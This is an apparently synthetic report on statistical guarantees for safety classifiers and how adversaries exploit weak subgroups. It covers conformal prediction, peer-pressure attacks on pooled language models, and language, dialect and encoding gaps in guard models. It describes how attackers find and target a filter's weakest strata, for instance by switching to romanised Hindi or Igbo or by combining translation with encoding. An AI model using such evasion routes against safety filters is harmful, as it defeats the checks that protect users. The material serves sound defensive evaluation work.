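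A guarantee can cover a restricted family of subgroups, even an infinite one, though not every possible subgroup. For example, if a program represents each request as a point in space, the family could contain every ball, meaning all the requests within some distance of some centre. Barber and colleagues proved that their method, which gives each input the most cautious threshold among its groups, satisfies the guarantee for any family, as long as it counts only groups above the minimum share. How cautious the thresholds become depends on how rich the family is.

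The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, used earlier for classes of classifiers, also measures the richness of a family of groups. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can shatter. A family shatters a set if, for every subset, including the empty set and the full set, some group contains all the inputs in that subset and none of the others in the set.

Suppose each group consists of the requests whose length lies between two limits. Two requests of different lengths can be shattered, since limits can be chosen to include neither, just the shorter, just the longer, or both. Three can't, because any group that includes the shortest and the longest also includes the one in between. This family is infinite, but its VC dimension is 2. A list of 1,000 groups has a VC dimension of at most 9, because shattering ten inputs takes 1,024 groups. If each request is a point with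 1,000 coordinates and the groups are all the balls in that space, the VC dimension is 1,001.

Let V be the VC dimension and n the number of calibration examples. Barber and colleagues show that if V is well below

d × n / (ln n)²,

their method is nearly as precise as a version that knows the true error distribution in every group. At the other extreme, if V is at least 2n + 2, and the family shatters almost every handful of that size, no method can beat the crude solution. (This second result assumes that the guarantee has to hold for all exchangeable data. For independent draws, they could only prove it when V is far larger than n².)

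With 100,000 examples and a minimum share of 2%, the first condition requires V to be well below 15, and the second applies only when V is about 200,000 or more. Most interesting families fall between these values, and the theorems don't settle the question for them. For the balls in 1,000 dimensions, the expression above needs more than 13 million labelled examples just to reach V. The theorem also contains unspecified constants, so these figures only indicate how quickly the need for data grows.

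If attackers choose only groups that they can describe in 100 characters or fewer, a guarantee for all of those groups is possible in principle, given tens of millions of labelled examples. At 8 bits per character, there are fewer than 2⁸⁰¹ such descriptions, so the VC dimension of the groups they define is at most 800. In practice, the method would have to find the most cautious threshold among an astronomical number of groups. Barber and colleagues leave efficient computation as an open problem for nearly any family of groups.

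A low VC dimension means that learning the thresholds takes less data, but the guarantee can still require the filter to block many harmless requests. Suppose an attacker can see the filter's scores and picks harmful requests that score below some level u. The groups of this kind, one for each u, have a VC dimension of only 1. But if a filter with a single threshold has an overall miss rate below d, all its misses fall in the group made up of the lowest-scoring share d of harmful requests. To keep the miss rate in this group at α, the filter has to lower its overall miss rate to α × d, just as if the family contained every subgroup.

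### Classifiers can be better than their certificates

These theorems show only that a finite sample, without further assumptions, can't prove that a filter is right about every request anyone will ever send. A filter could still be right about all of them, and none of the theorems shows that a particular classifier has a weak subgroup.

In *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, Lee and Ren (2025) simulated predicting a numerical outcome from one input between 0 and 10, with the outcome five times as noisy above 8 as below it. They used split conformal prediction with an error limit of 20%. With a score from a simple linear model, the error rate was far too high for some inputs, most likely those above 8. With a more flexible score that estimated the spread of outcomes at each input, the error rate was close to the limit or below it across the whole range. Both scores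 had the same formal guarantee, which covered only the average error rate over all inputs.

Additional assumptions can let us prove more about a method's coverage. Barber and colleagues mention a large literature that assumes the outcome's distribution changes smoothly with the input. Under this assumption, a method can learn about an input from its neighbours, and the coverage at each input approaches the target as the data grow. The assumption is hard to defend for safety classifiers, because adversarial examples show that a tiny change to an input can greatly change its score.

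#### Text is not continuous

The theorems about single inputs and about subgroups above a given size both exclude inputs with positive probability. Every text prompt someone might send has a positive probability, however small, so strictly speaking the theorems don't apply to chatbots.

The exclusion matters for common prompts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, explains that a limit is achievable at each input if there are only a few distinct inputs and far more calibration examples than inputs. Each input can then be treated as a named group. A prompt that makes up 1% of the traffic will appear about 100 times among 10,000 calibration examples, which is enough to calibrate a 5% limit for that prompt alone.

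For rare prompts, the exclusion makes almost no difference. If a prompt has probability p, the chance that it appears among n calibration examples is at most np. The two-worlds argument then shows that the prediction set must include each label with probability at least 1 − α − np. With α = 5%, 10,000 calibration examples and a prompt whose probability is one in a billion, this bound is 94.999% instead of 95%. An attacker can always make a prompt this rare, for instance by adding a few random words.

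In *Distribution-free inference for regression*, Lee and Barber (2021) asked when data can determine the probability that an input has a certain label, such as the share of human reviewers who would call a request harmful. They sought an interval that contains this probability for, say, 95% of randomly drawn inputs, without any assumptions about the distribution. The answer depends on the effective support size M, roughly the number of distinct inputs that account for most of the traffic.

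If M is much larger than n², the intervals can't become narrow however much data there is, just as with continuous inputs. If M is much smaller than n², their width can shrink in proportion to

M^(1/4) / n^(1/2).

The dividing line is at n² because repeats begin to appear there. A sample of 100,000 prompts from a million equally common ones contains about 5,000 pairs of identical prompts. A sample of the same size contains about 50 pairs if it is drawn from 100 million such prompts, and almost certainly none if it is drawn from a trillion.

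When a prompt repeats, its several labels make it possible to separate disagreement among reviewers from errors in the model's estimate. Chance determines which prompts repeat, so the model's average error on repeated prompts also indicates its average error on the rest. With a million equally common prompts and 100,000 examples, the intervals can therefore be fairly narrow even though about nine in ten new prompts don't appear in the sample.

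This is again an average guarantee, so an attacker can choose a prompt where the interval is wrong. Long requests also seldom repeat word for word, so M is presumably far above n² for most chatbot traffic. Lee and Barber show that their lower limit on the interval's width stays the same even if we know exactly how often people send each prompt, so a huge log of unlabelled conversations can't replace the missing labels.

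### The worst subpopulation of a given size

A developer who can't certify every subgroup can still estimate how bad the worst one is. Li and colleagues give a formula for the worst-case error introduced earlier. Let Z stand for the attributes that may define a subpopulation, μ(Z) for the error rate among inputs with attributes Z, and d for the minimum share. The worst-case error is then

W(d) = the minimum, over η, of η + (1/d) × E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)].

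The minimum occurs at the value of η for which a share d of the population has an error rate above η, counting some inputs with a rate of exactly η if there are ties. At that value, the formula gives the average error rate over the share d of the population with the highest error rates. People in finance use the same formula for the average loss in the worst cases and call it conditional value-at-risk.

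In this made-up example, attackers can translate a harmful request, encode it (for instance, by replacing letters with numbers) or do both.

| Type of harmful request | Share | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 0.5% |
| Translated only | 6% | 5% |
| Encoded only | 3% | 10% |
| Translated and encoded | 1% | 60% |

The overall miss rate is 1.65%. The worst twentieth of the population consists of all the encoded requests and a sixth of the requests that are only translated. With η at 5%, the formula gives 5% + 20 × (1% × 55% + 3% × 5%) = 19%. The e/d bound is higher, at 33%, because it allows for an attacker who can pick out individual errors within each type.

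In this example, if the highest acceptable miss rate is instead fixed at 10%, every subpopulation with a share above about 12% stays within that limit. Li and colleagues call this cutoff a certificate of robustness. A smaller cutoff is better because the guarantee then covers smaller subpopulations.

The choice of attributes affects which failures an analyst finds. Checking only for translation would show a miss rate of about 13% among translated requests, and checking only for encoding would show 22.5% among encoded ones. Neither check would reveal the 60% miss rate among requests that are both translated and encoded. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, whose errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. When they used all the available patient data as attributes, the loss in the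 worst 5% of patients was as much as six times the average.

They also tested whether the measure helps in choosing a model. Four image classifiers had to recognise 62 types of buildings and land use in satellite pictures. On pictures from before 2014, all four were right about 60% of the time. One had the lowest average loss, but the worst-case measure favoured another, based on a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, which did clearly better on the worst subpopulations. On pictures from 2016 to 2018, the favoured model was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. On pictures from Africa, the hardest region, it was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%. This is only one comparison of four models, but it suggests that the measure can reveal weaknesses that an average does not show.

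The estimate avoids the impossibility theorems by assuming that a second model can learn μ(Z), which nobody observes directly. The analyst trains this model to predict the classifier's errors from the attributes, ranks held-out inputs by predicted error, averages over the worst share d, and corrects this average with the errors that actually occurred there. Li and colleagues prove that the result is accurate if the second model learns the error rates well enough. If the model overlooks a weak group, the corrected figure is roughly the true error rate of the wrong group, which can't be higher than the worst-case error. An attacker who finds the overlooked group will do better than the estimate suggests. Using the whole prompt as the attribute would remove the need to choose attributes, but the model would again have to learn error rates at inputs that nobody has sampled.

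### Limiting how uneven the error rate is

Lee and Ren propose a target between an overall limit and a limit at every input. Let a(x) be the error rate at input x once the calibration set is fixed. For a number k of at least 1, L^k coverage requires that

(E[a(X)^k])^(1/k) ≤ α.

With k = 1, this is the ordinary limit on the overall error rate. Larger values of k give more weight to inputs with high error rates, and as k grows, the condition comes closer to limiting the error rate at every input. The share of inputs with an error rate of at least ε can't exceed (α/ε)^k. If α is 10%, at most half of all inputs can have an error rate of 20% or more with k = 1, a quarter with k = 2, and an eighth with k = 3.

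L^k coverage also improves the e/d bound. By Hölder's inequality, the error rate in any subgroup with share d is at most α/d^(1/k). The table gives this limit for α = 1%.

| Share of the subgroup | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 32% | 5.6% |

This would protect strongly against an attacker who chooses subgroups, but Lee and Ren explain that it is hard to achieve for k above 1 when inputs are continuous. The average of a(X)² is the probability that the prediction set would miss two independent labels for the same input, and ordinary data contain only one label per input. If the text alone determines whether a request is harmful, a(x) is always 0 or 1, so a(x)^k equals a(x). The condition then requires an overall error rate of at most α^k. With α at 1%, that is 0.01% for k = 2 and one in 100 million for k = 4.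 The limits in the table would therefore again come from a very low overall error rate.

Lee and Ren instead apply the condition to neighbourhoods. They replace the error rate at x with a weighted average of error rates around a randomly chosen centre, where closer inputs count for more. For k = 2, the procedure is:

1. Draw n/2 random centres and assign two calibration examples to each.
2. Weight each pair by how close both examples are to their centre.
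3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the weighted share of pairs with two errors is at most α², after a small correction.

The two examples stand in for the two missing labels. The resulting guarantee needs no assumptions about the distribution, although it uses an estimate of each neighbourhood's total weight. In the simulation with the noisy region above 8, the method gave wider prediction sets than split conformal prediction when the score was poor, which lowered the error rate for most inputs. With the better score, the two methods gave similar sets. Larger values of k need k examples for each neighbourhood and far more data overall, so Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 for most purposes.

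Since the method uses a single threshold for all inputs, it protects difficult neighbourhoods by making the classifier more cautious everywhere. A filter would therefore block more harmless requests in every language because of high miss rates in a few. With a 5% limit and k = 2, at most 1% of neighbourhoods can have a miss rate of 50% or more, compared with 10% under an ordinary overall limit. This makes it harder for an attacker to find a weak neighbourhood by trying them at random, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who already knows where the weak 1% lies.

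## How much an adversary gains by choosing: experiments

The e/d bound gives the most an adversary could gain by choosing inputs, but few adversaries can see which inputs a classifier gets wrong. An experimenter can measure the actual gain by running the same attack on inputs picked at random and by an adversary, and comparing the error rates. Hu and Su did this with language models that read other AI agents' answers before giving their own.

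### Multiple-choice questions under peer pressure

The main experiment used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and 300 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions.

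Each model first answered alone. Hu and Su then averaged the four models' probabilities and calibrated the pooled system by split conformal prediction on half of the questions, with an error limit of 10%. The resulting rule kept every answer with a pooled probability of at least about 0.10. They repeated this for 2,000 random splits and averaged the results.

The models then saw each question again, followed by one-line messages, such as "I think this answer is (B)", from six invented peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The pooled system's coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. One peer had a title such as lab supervisor, but leaving out the title made little difference. Coverage rose slightly when the peers disagreed or all gave the right answer.

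With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 90% for Gemma. The models' confidence did not predict these differences. Qwen and Gemma were about equally confident when answering alone, but pressure lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.75 for Qwen and only 0.15 for Gemma. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model that Hu and Su tested, was also the most confident, and its coverage fell to 63%. A better predictor was how often a model switched from its own answer to its peers' in a trial run, even when the trial used a different kind of task. In a wider test with six models and seven kinds of task, coverage under pressure was 69.8%.

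### What choosing adds

So far the adversary has attacked every question. The next table shows results when the adversary attacks only a tenth of them, for different ways of choosing that tenth.

| Which tenth of the questions | Requires the correct answers? | Coverage without pressure | Coverage under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | about 90% | about 76% |
| Lowest confidence reported by the system | No | 92.2% | 51.9% |
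| Lowest probability for the correct answer | Yes | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| Next-lowest probability for the correct answer | Yes | 87.3% | 47.4% |

Pressure lowers coverage on a random tenth of the questions by 14.3 points, which is the effect of manipulation alone. The attacker in the second row first sends the questions without pressure, notes how confident the system is, and then attacks the tenth with the lowest confidence. This lowers coverage by 40.2 points, so about 48% of the attacks end in an error, roughly double the rate of about 24% for random questions.

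Two other attackers did nearly as well with less information. One saw only the prediction sets and attacked the questions with the largest ones, causing a 37.9-point drop. The other never contacted the system before the attack, so a defender watching for suspicious probing would not notice it. This attacker used Qwen2.5-32B, which was not part of the pool, to guess which questions would be hard for the system, and caused a 36.4-point drop.

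These attackers would have gained little or nothing by choosing questions without also applying pressure. When the system is unsure, it spreads its probability over several answers, so the prediction set contains most of them, usually including the correct one. Coverage on the tenth of questions where the system is least confident is therefore slightly above average before the attack. But the correct answer often only just clears the threshold, and pressure then pushes it out of the set. Choosing helps these attackers because they can pick the questions on which pressure works best.

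The third row of the table shows the opposite case, the tenth of questions where the correct answer gets the lowest probability. The error rate on these is 86.6% without any pressure. At the system's overall error rate, the e/d bound for a tenth of the population is 99%, so these questions are close to the worst case. The system is confidently wrong about them, and pressure raises coverage slightly by moving probability away from the wrong answer it favors. Hu and Su conclude that attacking these questions gains nothing, which is true if the attacker wants to lower coverage. An attacker who only wants errors could send these questions without the fake peers.

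To find them, an attacker needs to know both the correct answers and the probabilities that the system gives those answers. This is hard for exam questions but much easier for a safety filter that reveals its scores, because attackers know that their own requests are harmful.

Hu and Su's main result is the last row, which they call the targeted band. It contains the questions where the correct answer is barely included in the set. Coverage there fell from 87.3% to 47.4%, about the same loss as the attackers who didn't have the answers caused on the questions they chose.

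Someone who monitors only average coverage would see little of this loss. When the attacker pressures only the least confident tenth of the questions, overall coverage falls from 90.1% to 86.0%, because a 40-point loss in a tenth of the questions lowers the average by only 4 points.

These figures come from few questions. A tenth of the 300 questions is 30, and only about 15 of those are in the test half of any one split. Coverage in the targeted band had a standard deviation of about 20 points between splits, with and without pressure. The differences between the three attackers are therefore too small to mean much. The gap of more than 20 points between chosen and random questions is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

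Lower coverage can also lead to wrong actions. Hu and Su tested a published safety rule under which the system acts on its own if the prediction set contains a single answer, and otherwise asks a human. When pressure changed the pooled system's top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer in 12.1% of cases, so the system would have acted on it without asking anyone. For Qwen2.5-32B alone, the figure was 71.4%.

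### Why the usual repairs fail

Reweighting the calibration examples to resemble the new inputs changes nothing here, because the questions are the same. Setting a separate threshold for each model doesn't solve the problem either, since three of the four models stayed well below their 90% target. Separate thresholds worked better with a 95% target, where Qwen recovered to about 90% and Mistral to about 88%.

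Setting a stricter error limit for the pooled system also helps only partly. Lowering the limit from 10% to 5% reduced the coverage shortfall in the targeted band from 43 points to 21, but the average prediction set under pressure grew from 2.4 to 3.3 of the four options.

Calibrating on answers that the models had given under pressure did restore overall coverage, to 90.0%, and raised coverage in the targeted band to 83.9%. The new rule keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.009, so the sets contain 3.1 of the four options on average. Under the safety rule, the system then acts alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack with the original threshold.

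Hu and Su argue that defenders can rarely use this repair because they would have to know in advance which questions will come under pressure. Defenders could avoid this requirement by applying the looser threshold to every question that arrives with messages from other agents, but the system would then ask a human almost every time, and the threshold would suit only the kind of pressure the defender had rehearsed.

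It is unclear how far the results extend beyond small models from 2024 and multiple-choice questions. The results also depend on the scoring rule. Hu and Su found no collapse with a second common rule, which adds answers in order of probability until their total probability is high enough. However, its sets nearly always contained all four options, so the correct answer could hardly be left out. They did not test a safety filter or attack a deployed product, so the 40-point loss does not estimate how much a filter would lose. A developer could run the same comparison between random and chosen inputs on a filter.

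### Weak classes that an average hides

Choosing a stratum helps an adversary only if the classifier does much worse on some strata than on average. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, looked for such strata in image classifiers. They used CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of models that match images to text and can therefore sort pictures into any named classes. They calibrated the models on ordinary photos from 1,000 classes, with an error limit of 10%, and then tested them on sketches of the same things. No adversary was involved in the change from photos to sketches.

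Overall coverage on the sketches was about 86% for all three families, but in the worst classes it was zero. Each class had only 50 sketches, so some would have low coverage by chance. Sharma and Dutta simulated a predictor with 90% coverage in every class and found that practically no class would score below 70%, whereas 10% to 12% of classes did with the real models.

An adversary who could pick the class would raise the error rate from 14% to about 100%, but would first have to find the weak classes. Results on ordinary photos hardly help, since no measure Sharma and Dutta took from them had a correlation above 0.19 with coverage on the sketches. Accuracy on the sketches had a correlation of about 0.7. The defender therefore needs labelled sketches, which are expensive. An attacker who draws a sketch already knows what it shows. About 30% of the worst classes were the same across the model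 families, so an attacker could also learn something about the weak classes by practising on a public model.

Most repairs improved average coverage but not coverage in the worst class. Separate thresholds for each class, calibrated on photos, raised coverage in the worst class of photos from about 20% to just over 50%, but did not raise it in the worst class of sketches. A method that adapts to unlabelled sketches brought overall coverage back to about 90%, but coverage in the worst class stayed at zero. For CLIP, even a coverage target of 99.9% raised coverage in the worst class only to 31%, and the average prediction set then contained 453 of the 1,000 classes.

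Only calibration on labelled sketches from every class made a large difference. It raised CLIP's worst class to 75%, while the average prediction set grew from 27 to 39 classes. With 15 labelled sketches per class (15,000 in all), the worst class reached about 53%. Larger models were more accurate on average, but the share of classes below 70% stayed between 10% and 13%.

Another of their test sets, ImageNet-A, comes closer to selection by an adversary. It consists of unaltered photos that its creators kept because an earlier classifier had got them wrong. With the same 90% target, coverage on these photos was 82% for CLIP, 74% for SigLIP and 65% for OpenCLIP. Choosing photos that one classifier got wrong thus seems to have raised the error rates of quite different classifiers from about 10% to between 18% and 35%. Some of the increase may come from other differences between these photos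 and the calibration photos.

### Impostors who choose whom to impersonate

Face recognition is a practical case in which the adversary alters nothing. A verification system compares a new photo with one on file, for example in a passport, and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. Its false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it accepts. Testers have often estimated this rate from random pairs of people, many of which are easy to tell apart, such as a young woman and an old man.

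A real impostor would avoid such pairs and look for a stolen passport whose owner is of the same sex, of a similar age and from the same part of the world. This takes little extra effort, and it also helps if a border guard looks at the photo.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured how much this choice helps. They work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face recognition algorithms. They compared about 442,000 photos from immigration benefit applications with about as many photos of other people, giving 195 billion pairs of different people from 24 countries. For each of the 126 algorithms, they fixed the threshold at which it wrongly accepted about 3 in 100,000 pairs in a separate collection of US police photos.

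In an example covering all 24 countries, the false match rate in every country was more than ten times as high for pairs of the same sex, age group and country of birth as for random pairs. The rate rose from about 0.016% to 0.47% for photos of people born in Vietnam, and from about 0.0003% to 0.009% for people born in Poland. Grother and colleagues also cite a test for the US Department of Homeland Security in which matching impostors by age, sex and race increased the false match rate of a leading commercial algorithm about a hundredfold.

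At the nominal rate of 0.003%, an impostor would need about 33,000 stolen passports for one success. An impostor who used only passports of people from their own country, sex and age group would need about 210 if Vietnamese and about 11,000 if Polish. Impostors' chances therefore depend partly on their own faces, which they cannot choose.

Finer choices would help the adversary even more. Grother's slides list twins and siblings among the causes of high similarity scores between different people, and give 0.7% as the share of people in the US who have an identical twin.

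NIST has changed its reporting accordingly. *FRTE Demographics*, its web page of results for current algorithms, still sets each threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.003%. But its table gives the rates for pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and lists the best and worst among 50 such groups. A buyer can therefore see how often an impostor would succeed by choosing a target from their own group. Grother and colleagues mention that Australia's foreign ministry uses only same-sex pairs in the tests it sponsors. Using harder pairs to set the threshold raises it for the same target rate, so the system will reject more genuine travellers.

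All these experiments measure what impostors would gain by choosing well. They don't show how often real impostors do so.

### Do real attackers move?

The best measurements of real attackers changing targets come from payment cards. Criminals used to copy a card's magnetic stripe and shop with the copy. Chips make this much harder, but only in shops whose terminals can read them, and they don't protect online purchases. From October 2015, US shops without chip terminals could be held responsible for losses from counterfeit cards.

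Counterfeit fraud then fell in shops with chip terminals and rose in shops without them. TechTarget's *Visa reports EMV chip cards thwart fraud, but criminals adapting* gives Visa's figure for the fall, 70% between December 2015 and September 2017. A 2016 article distributed by the credit bureau Experian gives a Mastercard figure for the rise, 77%, and attributes it to criminals moving to a "weaker link" while they still could. The figures come from different card networks and periods, so they can't show how much of the increase was fraud that had moved. But they suggest that fraudsters respond within about a year, so attack data from before a new defence may be a poor guide to later attacks.

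That route has mostly closed. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that nearly 90% of in-person card payments in 2022 used a chip card in a chip terminal, up from less than 5% in 2015.

It is less clear whether chips also pushed fraud online. In many countries, the rate of fraud in payments without a physical card rose significantly right after the switch to chips in the 2000s, which the Kansas City Fed attributes to fraudsters changing targets. American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* describes a US dispute between shops and card networks over whether chips caused such a shift, which seemed to begin before chips were widespread.

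Attacks can also move to places with weaker defenses without any decision by the attacker. In 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, about rules in places such as Taiwan that require advertisers to prove their identity. According to an excerpt on the blog Awesome Capital (2025), verification reduced scam advertisements there by up to 29%. But when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often in other countries. The harm to consumers moved along with the revenue, according to one of the documents.

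Spammers' better-documented response to filters is to alter their messages. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early overview of the problem, describes spammers who put stray punctuation inside words or padded their messages with common English words to confuse filters. There seem to be far fewer measurements of spammers or malware authors moving to the languages, topics or file types where a filter is weakest. The card figures are the closest substitute, but they concern a physical security feature and not a classifier, so we can't use them to estimate how quickly attackers would find a filter's weak strata.

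## How safety classifiers' errors vary by language, dialect, harm category and input type

Studies from 2026 found large differences in safety classifiers' error rates between languages, dialects and harm categories, all of which an outsider can recognise. The groups with high error rates vary by classifier. In some of these groups, the classifier catches nearly all harmful requests but also blocks most harmless ones.

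### Poor discrimination and misplaced thresholds

A filter can do badly in a language for two reasons, which need different fixes. Its scores may not separate harmful requests from harmless ones (poor discrimination). Or the scores may separate the two well but run higher or lower than in English, so a threshold that suits English doesn't suit that language (a misplaced threshold). The table gives made-up scores for eight requests in each of three languages. The filter flags requests that score at least 0.5.

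| Language | Scores of harmless requests | Scores of harmful requests | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| B | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| C | 0.10, 0.35, 0.55, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.85 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 for language B would remove all the errors there. The developer only needs enough labelled examples to find the right threshold, as in calibration within categories. No threshold works well for language C, because catching all four harmful requests would mean flagging three of the four harmless ones. The developer needs a better model for that language.

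The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC is 1 in languages A and B. It is 0.63 in language C, where the harmful request scores higher in 10 of the 16 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. Harmful requests get through in both B and C, so an attacker has no reason to care about the difference in AUC between them.

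### Hate speech in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured both error rates and the AUC for five openly available systems. Native speakers wrote or checked the test cases. Each of the eleven languages had about 140 statements of implicit hate, which contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and at least 418 harmless statements that resemble hate, for instance because they quote it to object to it. The Hindi cases are in Latin script, which many people use for informal Hindi online. The table gives some results for a toxicity classifier and two multilingual guard models, PolyGuard and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.

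| System | Language | Harmless flagged | Hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | French | 41.9% | 54.3% | 0.53 |
| Toxicity classifier | Portuguese | 57.8% | 24.6% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3Guard | English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard | Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3Guard | Hindi | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| PolyGuard | Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |
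| PolyGuard | Hindi | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 |

Qwen3Guard barely separates hateful from harmless statements in Arabic and Hindi. Its AUC is so close to 0.5 that no threshold would catch most of the hateful statements without also flagging most of the harmless ones. PolyGuard roughly does this in Arabic, flagging most statements of both kinds. Individual native speakers can tell the two apart much better, with the equivalent of an AUC of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

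The toxicity classifier has both faults. It discriminates poorly in all eleven languages, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.64. Its scores also vary by language, and a typical harmless statement scores 0.03 in French but 0.83 in Portuguese. A single threshold of 0.5 therefore causes more misses in French and more false alarms in Portuguese. Separate thresholds would even out the errors between languages, but the classifier would still make many errors.

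An adversary who switches languages can raise a more capable guard's miss rate by a larger factor. Sabadin and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters. In nine of the languages, the average AUC was 0.65 for the small version and 0.81 for the large one, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. Switching from English to romanised Hindi raises the small version's miss rate about fivefold, from 15% to 72%, and the large version's ninefold.

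Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard both flag fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in any other language, but they also miss the most hate in Hindi. Their false alarm rates alone would therefore make them seem to work better in Hindi than they do.

These guard models are built to judge requests to a chatbot, so hate speech moderation is outside their intended task. All three researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, a company whose moderation systems follow the approach the paper recommends, although they didn't test any of its products.

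### Few misses but many false alarms

Another guard errs in the opposite direction. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from its developer, Astroware AI, describes two guard models that screen requests in 46 languages. The table gives the error rates Astroware AI reported for each language group.

| Language group | False alarms, 0.8 billion parameters | Misses, 0.8 billion | False alarms, 4 billion | Misses, 4 billion |
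|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The smaller model caught more than 90% of harmful requests in every group, but it flagged about two-thirds of the harmless ones in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups.

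For the smaller model, the English row in the table is a better baseline than the English rates in the accompanying text (4.3% false alarms and 9.5% misses), because those rates come from a different set of benchmarks. Compared with the English row, most other groups have about as many false alarms or fewer, and all have more misses. Using the rates from the text would instead give every other group far more false alarms than English and fewer misses.

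The figures for the two weak groups, Indic and Southeast Asian languages, probably describe only Hindi and Thai, so they may not hold for Tamil or Vietnamese. Hindi and Thai are the only languages from those groups in PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark the team also used, which has about 29,000 pairs of requests and answers in 17 languages. Weighting each group by its number of PolyGuardPrompts languages reproduces the published overall averages almost exactly.

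Raising the threshold for these languages would reduce the false alarms, but *HaloGuard 1.0* gives no AUC by language, so we can't tell how many more harmful requests would get through. In the Southeast Asian group, the larger model's false alarm rate is 10 points lower than the smaller model's, but its miss rate is 3 points higher. The pattern is similar in the Indic group. Part of the drop in false alarms may therefore come from the larger model flagging fewer requests of all kinds, harmful or not, as a higher threshold would.

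When an attacker switches from English to the group of Southeast Asian languages, the smaller model's miss rate rises 29-fold, from 0.3% to 8.7%, but the model still blocks more than nine in ten harmful requests. It also blocks most harmless requests in these languages, so its errors mostly affect people with harmless requests.

### Requests for misinformation

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on requests for articles that spread false claims. They wrote 440 requests in eight languages, turned them into templates and filled in names from 195 countries, which gave 83,660 requests per language. One of the models, ShieldGemma (27 billion parameters), had an explicit rule against misinformation in its instructions. It flagged 6% of the requests in English, between 2% and 5% in six other languages, and none in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

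An attacker gains little by switching from English to Igbo against ShieldGemma, because its miss rate is already 94% in English and can rise by at most 6 points. Against Llama Guard 3, the same switch raises the miss rate from 57% to 91%.

Llama Guard 3 flagged more requests in Urdu (50%) and Arabic (47%) than in English (43%). It may detect misinformation better in those languages, or it may just flag more requests of every kind. We can't tell which without false alarm rates, and Khan and colleagues didn't measure those for the guards. They wrote 400 requests about true claims but used them to test a fact-checking system instead.

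Llama Guard also misses some requests because its policy does not clearly cover them. Its harm categories include defamation and elections, but a false claim that full-time jobs were disappearing under a certain president does not clearly fit either one. Its miss rates therefore include both requests it failed to recognise and requests it was never meant to block.

### Dialects and identity groups

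In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) audited filters that check a user's description of an image before a generator draws it. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless descriptions in standard American English and had a language model rewrite each in five dialects, which gave 23,080 dialect versions.

The filters made different kinds of errors. NSFW-T, a small open classifier, flagged 15.6% of harmless descriptions in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service rarely flagged a harmless description in any dialect. Its miss rate was already 70.0% in standard English and rose to 73.1% in African American English and 74.6% in Jamaican English, so an attacker would gain little by switching to either dialect.

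NSFW-T shows both of the faults described earlier. In African American English, its average score rose by about the same amount for harmful descriptions (0.13) as for harmless ones (0.14). Its miss rate fell from 28.4% to 11.9% while its false alarm rate rose by a similar amount, so a higher threshold for this dialect might restore the original balance. In Chicano English, its average score rose by 0.23 for harmless descriptions but only 0.05 for harmful ones. This brought the average scores closer together, which a new threshold can't undo.

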